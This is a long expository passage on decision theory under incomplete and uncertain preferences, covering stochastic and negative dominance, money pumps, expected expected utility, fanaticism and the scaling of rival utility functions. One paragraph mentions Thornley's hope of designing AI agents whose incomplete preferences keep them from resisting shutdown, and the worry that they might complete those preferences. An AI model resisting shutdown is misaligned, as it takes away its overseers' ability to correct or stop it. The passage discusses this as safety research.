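They also argue directly for this verdict from three assumptions: transitivity, the sure-thing principle (you can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome), and the claim that only chances matter when all the outcomes are comparable. An argument from these assumptions can use a third prize, no holiday, which is worse than either trip. Take three equally likely states:

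| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alps | Beach | Nothing |
| Second | Nothing | Beach | Alps |
| Third | Beach | Nothing | Alps |
| Fourth | Beach | Alps | Nothing |

Each gamble differs from the next only in that a holiday in one state has been swapped with nothing in another, equally likely state. You can compare a holiday with nothing, so you should be indifferent to each swap, and by transitivity you should be indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. Both give you nothing in state 3, so by the sure-thing principle you can ignore that state, which leaves the two boxes before anyone added the $20. You should therefore be indifferent between those boxes and prefer whichever one gets the money.

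In *Parity, prospects, and predominance*, Doody raises an uncomfortable objection to always following stochastic dominance. Doing so can require you to choose an option that is no better than the alternatives and may even be likely to be worse. Suppose a lottery draws one of ten numbers. The first gamble gives you the beach on 1, the Alps on 2, the Alps with $10 on 3, and so on up to the Alps with $80 on 10. The second gamble moves each prize to the next number, with the prize on 10 moving to 1, and adds a dollar to every prize. On eight of the ten numbers, the second gamble gives you the same holiday as the first with $9 less. On the other two it gives you a different holiday, and if $81 isn't enough to settle your preference between the holidays, it isn't better there either. But it offers the same chances of the same holidays with an extra dollar, so stochastic dominance requires you to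 prefer it.

This result isn't a good reason to prefer the first gamble. If you repeated the move ten times, each gamble would look worse than the one before it in the same way, but every prize would be back on its original number with $10 added. Doody avoids a cycle of preferences by claiming only that you may choose the first gamble. Even so, the argument from the three assumptions seems stronger, because someone who rejects its conclusion has to say which harmless-looking swap is a mistake. Bader also defends stochastic dominance for incomplete rankings in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

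A person who keeps a set of utility functions and follows the unanimity rule takes this side of the dispute. She prefers the larger box because it has the higher expected utility whatever values a function gives the two holidays.

### A coin toss between two hard choices

A set of utility functions conflicts with a different principle, which Lederman (2023) calls negative dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The reasoning is that a lottery gives you only one of its prizes, so if you don't prefer any of them to any prize in the other lottery, nothing seems to explain your preference. Every reasonable theory of complete preferences satisfies this condition.

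Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, gives an example in which negative dominance conflicts with the independence axiom. Mira has five marbles and five matchsticks and likes both, but for different reasons. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks. She also has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, someone offers to toss a fair coin and make the first trade on heads and the second on tails.

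Mira doesn't prefer either of the game's prizes to what she already has, so negative dominance implies that she shouldn't prefer the game either. The argument that she should prefer the game assumes that each extra marble or matchstick is worth as much to her as the last and that she neither likes nor dislikes risk. The pair (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) affects only her matchsticks and averages to no change, so she is indifferent between this gamble and keeping what she has. The same is true of an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
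2. By independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and tossing a coin to decide which of these gambles to play. The toss gives her a one in four chance each of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Improve two of these prizes by adding four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). The four prizes are now (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and she should prefer this gamble to keeping what she has.
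4. Group the prizes differently. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is exactly as good to her as (4, −2), because only the marbles vary. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is exactly as good as (−2, 4).
5. By independence, the improved gamble is therefore exactly as good as the Hard Game, so she should prefer the Hard Game to keeping what she has.

Her preferences could come from a set of utility functions that give matchsticks a weight between 1/4 and 3/4 and marbles the rest:

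| Weight on matchsticks | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) | Hard Game | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Each trade is worse than no change on some utility functions, but the game is worth 1 on all of them. Anyone who follows the unanimity rule therefore prefers the game to no change and violates negative dominance.

Lederman finds this preference bizarre. Mira is stuck when she can make either trade or keep what she has. If a coin toss between the two trades replaces them, her choice becomes clear, although she doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake. He suggests that averages leave out something important. The Hard Game averages to one extra matchstick and one extra marble, as does a game that either gives her four of each or takes away two of each, but in the Hard Game she gains one thing only by losing the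 other.

He therefore develops a theory that keeps negative dominance and stochastic dominance but gives up independence in its usual form. This is a considerable loss for the decision-maker, because she used independence to cancel the shared chance of X and to represent her preferences by a set of utility functions.

Francis and Gustafsson keep independence-style reasoning and reject negative dominance. Suppose one job offers $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, and another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the first job is better on both counts if you value money and holidays linearly. You could reasonably prefer the first job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. Money and holidays explain this preference, so it isn't mysterious in the way Lederman suggests.

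A third solution is to restrict which outcomes can be unranked. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied conditions under which, if you can't rank either of two options against a third, you also can't rank a blend of the two against it. One extra marble and one extra matchstick is exactly halfway between Mira's two trades, and she clearly prefers it to no change, so to satisfy such a condition she would need a preference about at least one of the trades. Lederman objects that if she can reasonably be unable to rank giving up marbles for matchsticks against no change, the same should be true of the reverse trade. The only other way to keep both independence and negative dominance is to require her to rank everything.

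Negative dominance seems the easiest principle to give up, since the job example makes violating it look sensible. The decision-maker doesn't face this conflict in choosing between A and B, because all her utility functions rank good above middling, middling above bad and bad above X. An act can have a higher expected utility than another only if at least one of its outcomes has a higher utility than one of the other act's outcomes. So when the functions agree on the order of outcomes, any unanimous preference satisfies negative dominance. The conflict could arise if her acts led to torture as well as specks, because her functions disagree about which of those is worse.

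### An argument against leaving outcomes unranked

Negative dominance can also support the claim that every outcome is better than, worse than or exactly as good as every other. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue for this claim by combining negative dominance with a principle about what is good for each person. They circulated the argument in March 2024 as *Share the Sugar* and revised it in April 2025.

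Suppose life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable for a person, and an extra $1,000 in salary isn't enough to make the artist's life better than the banker's. Two people's lives depend on one toss of a fair coin:

| Lottery and result | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, heads | Artist | Banker |
| Lottery 1, tails | Banker | Artist |
| Lottery 2, heads | Artist + $1,000 | Artist |
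| Lottery 2, tails | Banker | Banker |

The argument has five premises:

- Negative dominance, now applied to which lottery is better instead of which one a person prefers.
- Personal good: if everyone has the same chance of existing under two lotteries, and one of them gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good prospects, that lottery is better. "Better prospects" means prospects that are better by stochastic dominance.
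- Incomparability transmission: if two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, the outcomes are incomparable too.
- Small improvements: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, one can slightly improve or slightly worsen it for somebody without making it comparable with either.
- Richness: the lotteries in the example are among the things one can compare.

Under lottery 2, the first person has the same chance of each career as under lottery 1, plus an extra $1,000 if she becomes an artist. The second person has the same prospects under both. Personal good therefore implies that lottery 2 is better. But two artists are incomparable with one artist and one banker, and so are two bankers. The small improvements premise implies that some small change to the two-artist outcome, such as the extra $1,000, leaves it incomparable with both outcomes of lottery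 1. Neither outcome of lottery 2 is then better than either outcome of lottery 1, so negative dominance implies that lottery 2 isn't better. Because of this contradiction, the five premises together rule out incomparable lives.

The argument also works for groups. In one example, there are two distant planets, and on each of them either one person will suffer the torture or 3^^^3 people will get a speck. The planets have opposite fates under the first lottery and the same fate under the second, which also makes the torture on one of them a second shorter. Nobody has worse prospects under the second lottery and one person has better ones, so personal good implies that the second lottery is better. If torture and specks are incomparable whatever happens on the other planet, negative dominance implies that it is not better. Tarsney and his co-authors use the same pattern against the view that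 an extra person's existence is neither better nor worse than their nonexistence, nor exactly as good.

Someone who cares about equality may question personal good, because they may think it matters whether people end up equally well off as well as whether they had equal chances. That objection doesn't help much here, because we can move the small improvement to the lottery with less equal outcomes. Incomparability transmission is also hard to deny in this example. If neither career is better for the person who has it, it is hard to say why changing one of two artists into a banker would make the outcome better or worse.

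Negative dominance is the most disputable premise, and Tarsney and colleagues themselves think it is the one that people committed to incomparability would most naturally reject. Those people would then also have to give up Deferentialism, the principle that lets you take the regular box, because Deferentialism implies negative dominance.

Lederman has also argued for the opposite conclusion. In April 2025, the month of the revision, he presented *Pareto for the People*, joint work with Jeremy Goodman, which gives a new argument that some situations are incomparable. The argument relies on a particular interpretation of moral impartiality. It doesn't depend on populations of different sizes, and its assumptions allow all individuals' levels of wellbeing to be comparable with one another. It is not yet settled whether the decision-maker must rank the specks against the torture.

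### Trades that leave a person worse off

So far the puzzles have involved a single choice. Another objection to unranked outcomes is that they let a person lose something over a series of choices. Suppose she has a voucher for the Alps and has no preference between the Alps and the beach. There are two kinds of money pump:

| Pump | First offer | Second offer | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | Swap the Alps for the beach | Swap the beach for the Alps with a $20 fee | Accepting both |
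| Single-sweetening | Swap the Alps for the beach | Swap the beach for the Alps with a $20 bonus | Refusing the first |

In the single-souring pump, she may accept both swaps, since neither gives her something she considers worse than what she has at the time. She then has the Alps with a $20 fee, when she could have kept the Alps without one. She could avoid this by swapping only for something she prefers, but in the single-sweetening pump that rule makes her refuse the beach and miss the bonus.

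Neither pump forces her to lose anything. She could have refused the second swap in the first pump, and accepted both swaps in the second, without acting against a preference. Pumps against cyclic preferences are stronger, and Francis and Gustafsson note that pumps against incomplete preferences need additional assumptions.

To avoid the single-souring pump, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you turned down earlier. Once she has given up the Alps for the beach, she can't accept the Alps with a fee. Thornley argues that this rule never makes a person act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive and she knows which choices are coming. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B if B is worse than A. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C, but then,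 by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A, and would have taken A.

To avoid the single-sweetening pump, she has to treat the two swaps as one plan. Accepting both gives her the Alps with a bonus, which she prefers to the Alps alone, so she should start by accepting the beach. This is easier than the resolute choice that protected the person who ignored small probabilities, who had to carry out a plan even after coming to think it was worse. Here the options are unranked when she has to choose, so she can follow the plan without choosing anything she considers worse.

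### A contract between two utility functions

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a system with incomplete preferences usually wastes something, and that it can do better by committing itself to more complete preferences. Wentworth had previously argued that such a system need not waste anything. Their example is two people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Each person corresponds to one utility function in a set, and the requirement that both agree corresponds to the unanimity rule.

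| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose that on 50 days they have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni. If they refuse every offer, David averages 2 and John 1.5. If John agrees to accept anchovy and David agrees to accept pepperoni, they get 50 days of anchovy and 50 of pepperoni, and David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

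The agreement could hurt David if the second kind of offer were more common. With 20 offers of anchovy for mushroom and 80 of pepperoni for anchovy, his total would fall from 260 to 220. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having David accept pepperoni with probability 1/4. David and John can then expect 80 days of anchovy, the same as without the agreement, and 20 days of pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected total rises from 260 to 280, and John's from 120 to 140.

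Their general claim covers any case in which a person prefers one option to another but can't rank a third option against either. They say that randomly adding preferences can shift probability from the worse option to the better one without changing the probability of the third. They conclude that a system with such gaps has a reason to commit to preferences that a single utility function can describe.

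They present the argument as a sketch and mention several difficulties. It assumes that both people expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they write the contract but not when they trade. Thornley replies that the gains come from planning, and that a person who looks ahead can plan without completing her preferences. If she expects the 100 pizza offers, she can decide in advance how often to accept each kind. If she can't look ahead, she won't notice any loss and has no reason to commit herself.

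Wentworth objects that people rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replies that someone who doesn't know can use probabilities. If accepting the beach gives her a 50% chance of later getting the Alps with a bonus, she can compare this gamble with keeping the Alps. If she prefers one, she should choose it, and if she prefers neither, either choice is acceptable. This seems right as a defence of incomplete preferences, although it assumes that she can plan for many possible offers. Committing to one utility function would be a useful shortcut for someone who can't.

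The dispute matters to Thornley partly because he hopes to design AI agents whose incomplete preferences keep them from resisting shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell think this proposal must either fail or find a way around their argument. Even if an agent loses nothing by leaving its preferences incomplete, it might still complete them if it is indifferent to doing so, and Thornley regards this as a serious unsolved problem.

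### When the gap is only ignorance

Most of these puzzles change if one outcome really is better and you don't know which. Suppose the Alps would be much better for you than the beach. If you knew this and could see inside the boxes, you would prefer the larger box on heads and the regular box on tails. If the beach would be much better, your preferences would reverse. You can no longer argue that your better-informed self would have no preference, so Deferentialism no longer supports the view that taking the $20 is optional. The larger box has the higher expected utility whichever holiday is better.

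The Hard Game is also less puzzling if Mira has an exact exchange rate between matchsticks and marbles but doesn't know what it is. On every weight in her range, at least one of the two trades is better than no change, so she knows that the game contains a prize worth having but can't tell which one it is. Negative dominance is true of the prizes' real values and fails only as a rule about what she can recognise as better. Someone who thinks the exchange rate is vague can say much the same, because the game is better however the rate is made precise.

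Tarsney and his co-authors' argument is consistent with the view of a person whose gap is ignorance, since she already believes that one outcome is better or that they are equally good. It also doesn't show which is better. If the decision-maker accepted all its premises, she would conclude that the specks and the torture have a definite ranking, but she would be no closer to knowing whether X is above −29,900.

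Money pumps also work on people who don't know which option is better, because they depend on what a person chooses and not on why. If someone guesses on Monday that the beach is better and on Tuesday that the Alps are better, she may pay $20 to get back the voucher she started with. But Thornley's rule is too strict if she has learned something in between. Suppose she swaps the Alps for the beach, then finds out that she would hate the beach. Paying $20 to return to the Alps is now sensible, even though she ends up worse off than if she had kept the first voucher. The rule suits true incomparability, where there is nothing to find out, but someone who may not know which option is better needs a rule that lets her change her mind when she learns more.

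## Put probabilities on the missing value

If X has a value for the decision-maker and she just doesn't know what it is, she can assign probabilities to the possible values of u(X), as people usually do with unknown quantities. A range of values alone left her unable to rank A and B. With probabilities, she can take an average and get a definite answer.

### Average over the possible values

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed this idea in the 1970s and called it "adaptive utility". A person starts with a probability distribution over the unknown parts of her utility function and revises that distribution as she learns how much she enjoys things.

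The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used a similar idea to answer L. A. Paul, who had objected that someone who has never tried Vegemite can't know how delicious or disgusting she would find it. Pettigrew replies by including the utility in the description of each state. In one state Vegemite is worth 70 to her, and in another it is worth −10. If she gives the first a probability of 1/4 and the second 3/4, trying it has an expected utility of 0.25 · 70 − 0.75 · 10 = 10. She can use other people's reactions to estimate these probabilities without knowing what Vegemite tastes like. Paul dislikes settling something as personal as parenthood from other people's reports, but her complaint is more about how one should live than about the arithmetic.

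In computer science the problem arises for software that has to choose on a user's behalf without knowing exactly what the user wants. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, examines the rule of averaging over the user's possible utility functions:

EEU(a) = Σ P(u) · EU(a, u)

The sum runs over the possible utility functions u, P(u) is the probability that u is correct, and EU(a, u) is the expected utility of act a under u. The first "expected" in the name refers to uncertainty about the utilities, and the second to uncertainty about what will happen.

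Suppose the decision-maker considers two hypotheses, that u(X) is −100 and that it is −1,000,000, and gives the second a probability of 10 percent. B is then worth 89.8 on the first hypothesis and −910.1 on the second:

EEU(B) = 0.9 · 89.8 + 0.1 · (−910.1) = −10.19

A is worth 60 on both, so she should choose A. She could have got the same result by averaging the two values of X, which gives −100,090, and using that number in the original formula. This shortcut works as long as learning how bad X is wouldn't change her estimate of how likely X is.

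Moral philosophers use the same rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The book's default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, with exceptions for theories that don't supply the quantities needed to calculate an average.

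Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates the rule with someone who could lie to avoid a slightly awkward moment. She assigns a probability of 1/3 to Kant's ethics and 2/3 to utilitarianism. On Kant's view, telling the truth scores 10 and lying scores −100, while on the utilitarian view telling the truth scores 1 and lying scores 2. Telling the truth therefore has an expected value of 4 and lying −32, so she should tell the truth even though she thinks it more likely that she ought to lie. Similarly, the decision-maker is 90 percent confident that B is better, but she should choose A because wrongly choosing B would be a much more serious mistake than wrongly choosing A.

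### The most extreme hypothesis tends to decide

If q is the probability that u(X) is −1,000,000, the average value of u(X) is −100 − 999,900 · q. This falls below the break-even value of −29,900 when q is above 0.0298, so the choice switches from B to A at about 3 percent. She may find it easier to say whether the probability of the bad hypothesis is above 3 percent than to state it exactly.

The threshold drops as the bad hypothesis gets worse:

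| Value of X on the bad hypothesis | Probability at which the choice switches to A |
|---|---|
| −100,000 | 29.8 percent |
| −1,000,000 | 2.98 percent |
| −1 billion | 0.003 percent |
| −1 trillion | 0.000003 percent |

Pessimistic hypotheses can lower B's value without limit, but optimistic ones can raise it only slightly. She is sure that X is worse than the bad outcome, so the most favourable hypothesis puts u(X) just below 0, and replacing −100 with 0 would raise B's value by only 0.1.

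A ceiling on the badness of specks, which seemed the least damaging way to extend her utility function, protects her only if she is certain of it. Suppose she is 99 percent confident in a ceiling of 10,000 and 1 percent confident that every speck adds −0.0001 without limit. The average value of X is then about −0.000001 · 3^^^3, and she must choose A. She would have to choose A even if she were 99.9999 percent confident in the ceiling.

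The average may not be finite. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to u(X) being −2, 1/4 to −4, 1/8 to −8 and so on. Each possibility contributes −1 to the average, so the total is minus infinity. Yet every possible value is finite, and the probability that X is bad enough to make A the better act is only about one in 16,000.

Baker calls a decision rule fanatical if an option with a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can outweigh everything else. Pascal's mugging is the usual example. In moral uncertainty, the same problem arises when a theory has enormous stakes. In Baker's example, the first option is worth 10 and the second is worth 5 under a moderate theory, while under a fanatical theory they are worth 5 and 1,000,000. Even if the fanatical theory has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, the second option has the higher expected value, about 15 compared with 10.

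Baker doubts that anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously can reply by leaving unbounded theories out of the calculation. Many people find it plausible that each extra happy life makes the world better by the same amount, and Bradley Monton has pointed out that another orphan's wellbeing matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. It also seems reasonable to value each extra happy day of one's own life equally, so it is hard to be certain that every rational utility function is bounded.

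She might instead keep the extreme hypotheses and flatten their effect. Baker considers passing each score x through a curve such as

U(x) = 100 · tanh(x/100)

which is nearly a straight line for small scores and levels off at 100 and −100. In his example this gives the moderate theory's option 9.97 and the other about 5, so the fanatical theory no longer decides. For the decision-maker, A's 60 becomes 53.7. B's two scores, 89.8 and −910.1, become 71.5 and −100, and B's average is 54.4. B narrowly wins, and it would still win if the bad hypothesis were a trillion times worse.

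The result depends on where the curve flattens. If she uses 1,000 in the formula instead of 100, B scores 8.5 and A scores 59.9. Baker himself objects that the curve can hide large differences in stakes. In another example, someone is 49 percent confident in a theory on which the first option is better by 100,000 and 51 percent confident in one on which the second is better by 10,000. The first option seems right, but the curve turns both differences into 100, so the second wins by 51 to 49. A person may also be unsure whether to use the curve at all. If she weighs that question by its stakes, the rule without the curve will usually have higher stakes, so the fanatical theory will usually decide her choice again.

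Caution about risk can keep a person from chasing an enormous gain, but it makes her more afraid of an enormous harm. As Baker notes, avoiding fanaticism about harms requires a willingness to accept risk. The curve builds in that willingness because −1,000 and −1,000,000 are almost equally bad on it. Someone facing a certain loss of 1,000 would therefore accept a large chance of losing a million in exchange for a small chance of losing nothing, and she may not want to take that attitude to X.

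Another proposal is to leave out whatever a person knows to be false, even if she gives it a small positive probability. This is a natural response to Pascal's mugger, since most people would claim to know that a stranger in the street doesn't have magic powers. Baker replies that nobody knows that every high-stakes moral theory is false, citing theories that absolutely forbid murder. The decision-maker also doesn't know whether harms add up without limit, because this is one of the questions she couldn't answer.

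The 10 percent case isn't fanatical, though. If she thinks there is one chance in ten that X is worth −1,000,000, B gives her one chance in 10,000 of something that bad, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. The problem arises when a hypothesis she barely takes seriously determines her choice because it is so extreme. A probability of 10 percent and one of a billionth may call for different treatment, but nobody has found a satisfactory threshold between them.

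### Change the unit and the choice changes

Even at 10 percent, A's win depends on the choice to put good at 100 and bad at 0 under both hypotheses, which she has not yet justified. She could write either hypothesis on another scale without changing any of the preferences it describes.

Let g be the distance from bad up to good, and h the distance from bad down to X. B's lead over A is then

0.299 · g − 0.001 · h

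Under the mild hypothesis, h equals g, and under the extreme one, h is 10,000 times g. The hypotheses specify only these ratios about X, which leaves two obvious ways to choose the unit.

1. She can set g at 100 on both hypotheses. Then h is 100 on the mild one and 1,000,000 on the extreme one, as before.
2. She can set h at 100 on both. Then g is 100 on the mild hypothesis and 0.01 on the extreme one.

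| Hypothesis | Probability | B's lead if g = 100 | B's lead if h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: X is as far below bad as good is above it | 0.9 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Extreme: X is 10,000 times as far below bad | 0.1 | −970.1 | −0.097 |
| Average | | −70.19 | 26.81 |

She should choose A with the first unit and B with the second, even though her probabilities are the same. In both columns, B is better on the mild hypothesis and A is better on the extreme one. But the extreme hypothesis counts for less in the last column, where its numbers are 10,000 times smaller. With that unit, she should choose A only if the extreme hypothesis has a probability above about 99.7 percent.

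The same thing can happen with ordinary numbers. Brian Tomasik's essay on the website Reducing Suffering quotes an example that Alex Mennen gave in 2013. Someone prefers the best of three outcomes to the middle one and the middle one to the worst. She thinks the gap in value between the worst and the best is equally likely to be two or ten times the gap between the worst and the middle. She chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery with a 20 percent chance of the best and an 80 percent chance of the worst. If we set the worst to 0 and the middle to 1, the lottery averages 1.2, so she should take it. If we keep the worst at 0 but set the best to 1, the lottery is worth 0.2 and the middle outcome averages 0.3, so she should refuse.

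Boutilier likewise warns that the recommendations of expected expected utility are sensitive to exactly how one represents the utility functions. He uses the axioms of decision theory to find the conditions under which the rule gives sensible decisions. The decision-maker therefore needs an exchange rate between the utility functions' units as well as a probability for each function. If a unit on the extreme hypothesis counts for more than about 0.28 of a unit on the mild one, A is the better choice, and if it counts for less, B is better.

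### Two envelopes

This resembles an old puzzle. You hold one of two sealed envelopes, and you know that one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains x, the other contains either 2x or x/2. These seem equally likely, so the other envelope should contain 1.25x on average, and you should swap. But after swapping, you could use the same argument to justify swapping back.

The mistake is to let x stand for different amounts. Suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20. If you hold the $10, swapping gains $10, and if you hold the $20, swapping loses $10. The average gain is zero. The argument treated the gain as x and the loss as x/2 without noticing that x is larger when you lose. (Versions in which the amounts can be arbitrarily large are harder, because their expected values can be infinite.)

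The decision-maker's two units give a similar pair of averages. The distance from bad down to X is, on average, 1,000.9 times the distance from bad up to good, but the distance from bad to good is, on average, about 0.9 times the distance from bad to X. The first average makes the distance to X look far larger than the distance to good, while the second makes them look almost equal. If the values were in dollars, she could check which comparison had gone wrong, but here she has no dollar amounts to check against.

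Tomasik, on Reducing Suffering, uses a choice between humans and elephants to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose you care about the amount of pleasure in brains, as measured by some physical process, and you can create either one happy human or two happy elephants. You have measured the human's pleasure at 1, and you think the two elephants' total is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. Their expected total is 1.25, so you should choose the elephants. In this case you have one utility function and are uncertain about a fact about elephants, and the human's measured pleasure sets the unit.

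Suppose you know all the facts about the brains but can't decide whether two elephants matter half as much as a human or twice as much. Each view is a separate utility function. If you give the two views equal probability and set the human's value to 1 in both, the elephants have the higher expected value, 1.25 to 1. But if you multiply every number in the first function by 1,000, which doesn't change its preferences, the human has the higher expected value, 500.5 to 251. Tomasik concludes that an average over moral views always contains an arbitrary assumption about their relative scale.

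Uncertainty about X could be of either kind. If the decision-maker were sure that each speck adds −0.0001 but didn't know how many people there were, her uncertainty would be factual and she could safely take an average. But she is unsure whether harms add up or approach a ceiling, which looks more like uncertainty between two utility functions.

### Ways to fix a common scale

The most natural choice for X is to fix the ordinary outcomes, as she did at first. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* similarly recommends that comparisons between species fix the value of human welfare and let the value of animal welfare vary, because people understand welfare through their own experiences and value those experiences directly. The decision-maker likewise knows what good and bad days are like, and neither of her hypotheses about enormous crowds changes those days.

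She can test this choice by imagining an offer to turn a bad day into a good one, which applies only if a particular hypothesis is true. For this test, the two hypotheses are equally likely. She probably doesn't care which one the offer depends on, since a good day doesn't seem to lose its value because 3^^^3 specks would be very bad. If she doesn't care, the difference in value between a bad day and a good one should be the same under both hypotheses. If the offer were instead to prevent X, she would presumably want it to apply if X is worth −1,000,000. Holding the badness of X fixed across the hypotheses conflicts with that preference.

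If she has such preferences, this seems a good reason for the first unit and therefore for A. Someone who sees the hypotheses as rival moral outlooks may have no answer to the test. She might think that on the extreme view an ordinary day is trivial and the specks matter about as much as anything can, which is close to fixing X.

A different approach sets the best outcome of every utility function at 1 and the worst at 0. Tomasik calls this the zero-one rule, and in one version of the elephant case it makes helping two elephants exactly as good as helping one human. But he thinks it leads to bad choices for someone torn between caring only about herself and caring about every animal on Earth. She can get much closer to the best outcome for herself than to the best outcome for all animals, so the rule will tend to favor selfish choices. It also doesn't work for a utility function that lacks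 a best or a worst outcome.

Her choice under this rule also depends on which acts she includes, even ones she has already rejected. If she includes only A and B, the better act on each hypothesis gets 1 and the other gets 0, so she should choose A when the extreme hypothesis is more than 50 percent likely. If she includes all five acts, C is the worst on both hypotheses, and it is so bad on the extreme one that the difference between A and B almost vanishes there. She should then choose B unless the extreme hypothesis is more than about 99.4 percent likely.

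Rescaling by variance depends less on the two extremes, but Baker argues that such statistical methods avoid fanaticism only by making the rule insensitive to how much is at stake. The decision-maker would then lose the main reason for averaging, which was that choosing B might be a much worse mistake than choosing A.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also propose a universal scale, which would express the strength of reasons in the same units across many moral theories. If such a scale exists, a theory really differs from an "amplified" version that ranks everything identically but makes it all matter 1,000 times more. The decision-maker would then need a probability for each amplified version of her two hypotheses. Baker doubts that evidence could help her assign these probabilities. A theory and its amplified version give the same verdicts for the same reasons and are equally simple, so only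 a bare intuition about how much morality matters can favor one over the other. If she can't rule out the most amplified versions, the problem of fanaticism returns.

Tarsney's more modest proposal, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, is to compare theories only within groups that share principles strong enough to support a common scale. The decision-maker's hypotheses about ceilings could form such a group, because they all give a single speck −0.0001 and agree about her ordinary days. The view that puts torture in a class of its own might not belong, since no finite unit expresses its value for torture.

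The decision-maker still has to justify her comparisons even if she is comparing only possible values for X, not theories. The philosopher Jennifer Carr suggested in 2020 that people could avoid comparisons between theories by giving probabilities to narrower moral hypotheses. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* argues in reply that people must still justify the comparisons, although they can put Carr's method into practice. The decision-maker's two numbers support the first claim, because neither is a theory, yet they led to opposite choices until she justified a unit.

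Tomasik would rather treat his moral views as factions in a parliament that bargain and divide resources than average them. Each faction only has to compare its own losses and gains. The extreme faction could give up its say in several decisions that don't involve X in return for A in this one, and the mild faction might welcome the trade. Such bargains work best when there are many decisions or a budget to divide. If the choice between A and B is the only one she will face, the factions have nothing to exchange, and she must use some other rule to choose.

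### What the probabilities are about

If you assign a 10 percent probability to u(X) being −1,000,000, it seems there must be some fact you are uncertain about. If morality is objective, that fact could be how bad the specks really are. If it isn't, Tomasik suggests that the probability could be about which view you would adopt after learning and thinking more. Either way, you can be right or wrong, and new arguments can reasonably change your estimate.

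The second account works well for someone whose values would settle after enough thought. It is less helpful if her conclusion would depend on which arguments she read first. She might end up at −100 if she began with the case for a ceiling, and at −1,000,000 if she began with the case for adding. The 10 percent would then reflect the order in which she is likely to read the arguments, and it is unclear why that should determine how much weight to give the specks now.

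Putting probabilities on u(X) gives her an expected utility only if she is certain that there is a number to find. She might think for as long as she liked and still have no value for X. If she gives this possibility a positive probability, she has to include it in the average. With an 80 percent chance of −100, 10 percent of −1,000,000 and 10 percent of no value, the average is undefined again. Leaving out the last possibility and rescaling the others would again treat it as if it had their average value, here −111,200.

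If X is incomparable with some of the alternatives, the method is more precise than her values are. It would give her a definite preference between A and B based on probabilities that don't represent uncertainty about anything. A set of utility functions without probabilities would then describe her position more accurately.

### Outcomes she cannot conceive

The method also requires that she can think of the possibilities. Carr, in *Epistemic Expansions* (2015), considers people who can't. Someone who has never tasted an oyster, had a child or been in a war may be unable to conceive of what it would be like, and so have no probability for it. Carr says such a person has a partial credence function, one that gives probabilities to some propositions and none to others. If it doesn't cover an act's possible outcomes, the act has no expected utility.

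In Paul's version of the problem, a prospective parent can think about the outcome "I have a child" but can't give it a utility. In Carr's, she can't think about the finer possibilities that would determine the utility. Pettigrew's method needs probabilities, but a person who can't imagine an experience may lack the thoughts she would assign them to. Pettigrew could reply that she can understand "it is worth 70 to me" without imagining the experience. This seems right if she has some evidence about such numbers, as she does for oysters.

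People who regard probabilities as dispositions to choose may deny that any are missing, because a person would still choose something if she had to bet. Carr answers that she may have only a disposition to acquire those dispositions once she has the concepts. Some thoughts also require the right experience or contact with the thing they are about. Shakespeare couldn't have had thoughts about the singer Cher, and he wasn't irrational for lacking them.

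For X, most of Carr's problem doesn't arise, because the decision-maker can imagine one person's speck and can understand a number like −1,000,000. It could still arise if harms combine in a way that nobody has thought of. She could assign a 5 percent probability to "something else", but she would have no value for it to put in the average. The problem would be worse for a future of merged minds, where she might not know what experiences there were to value.

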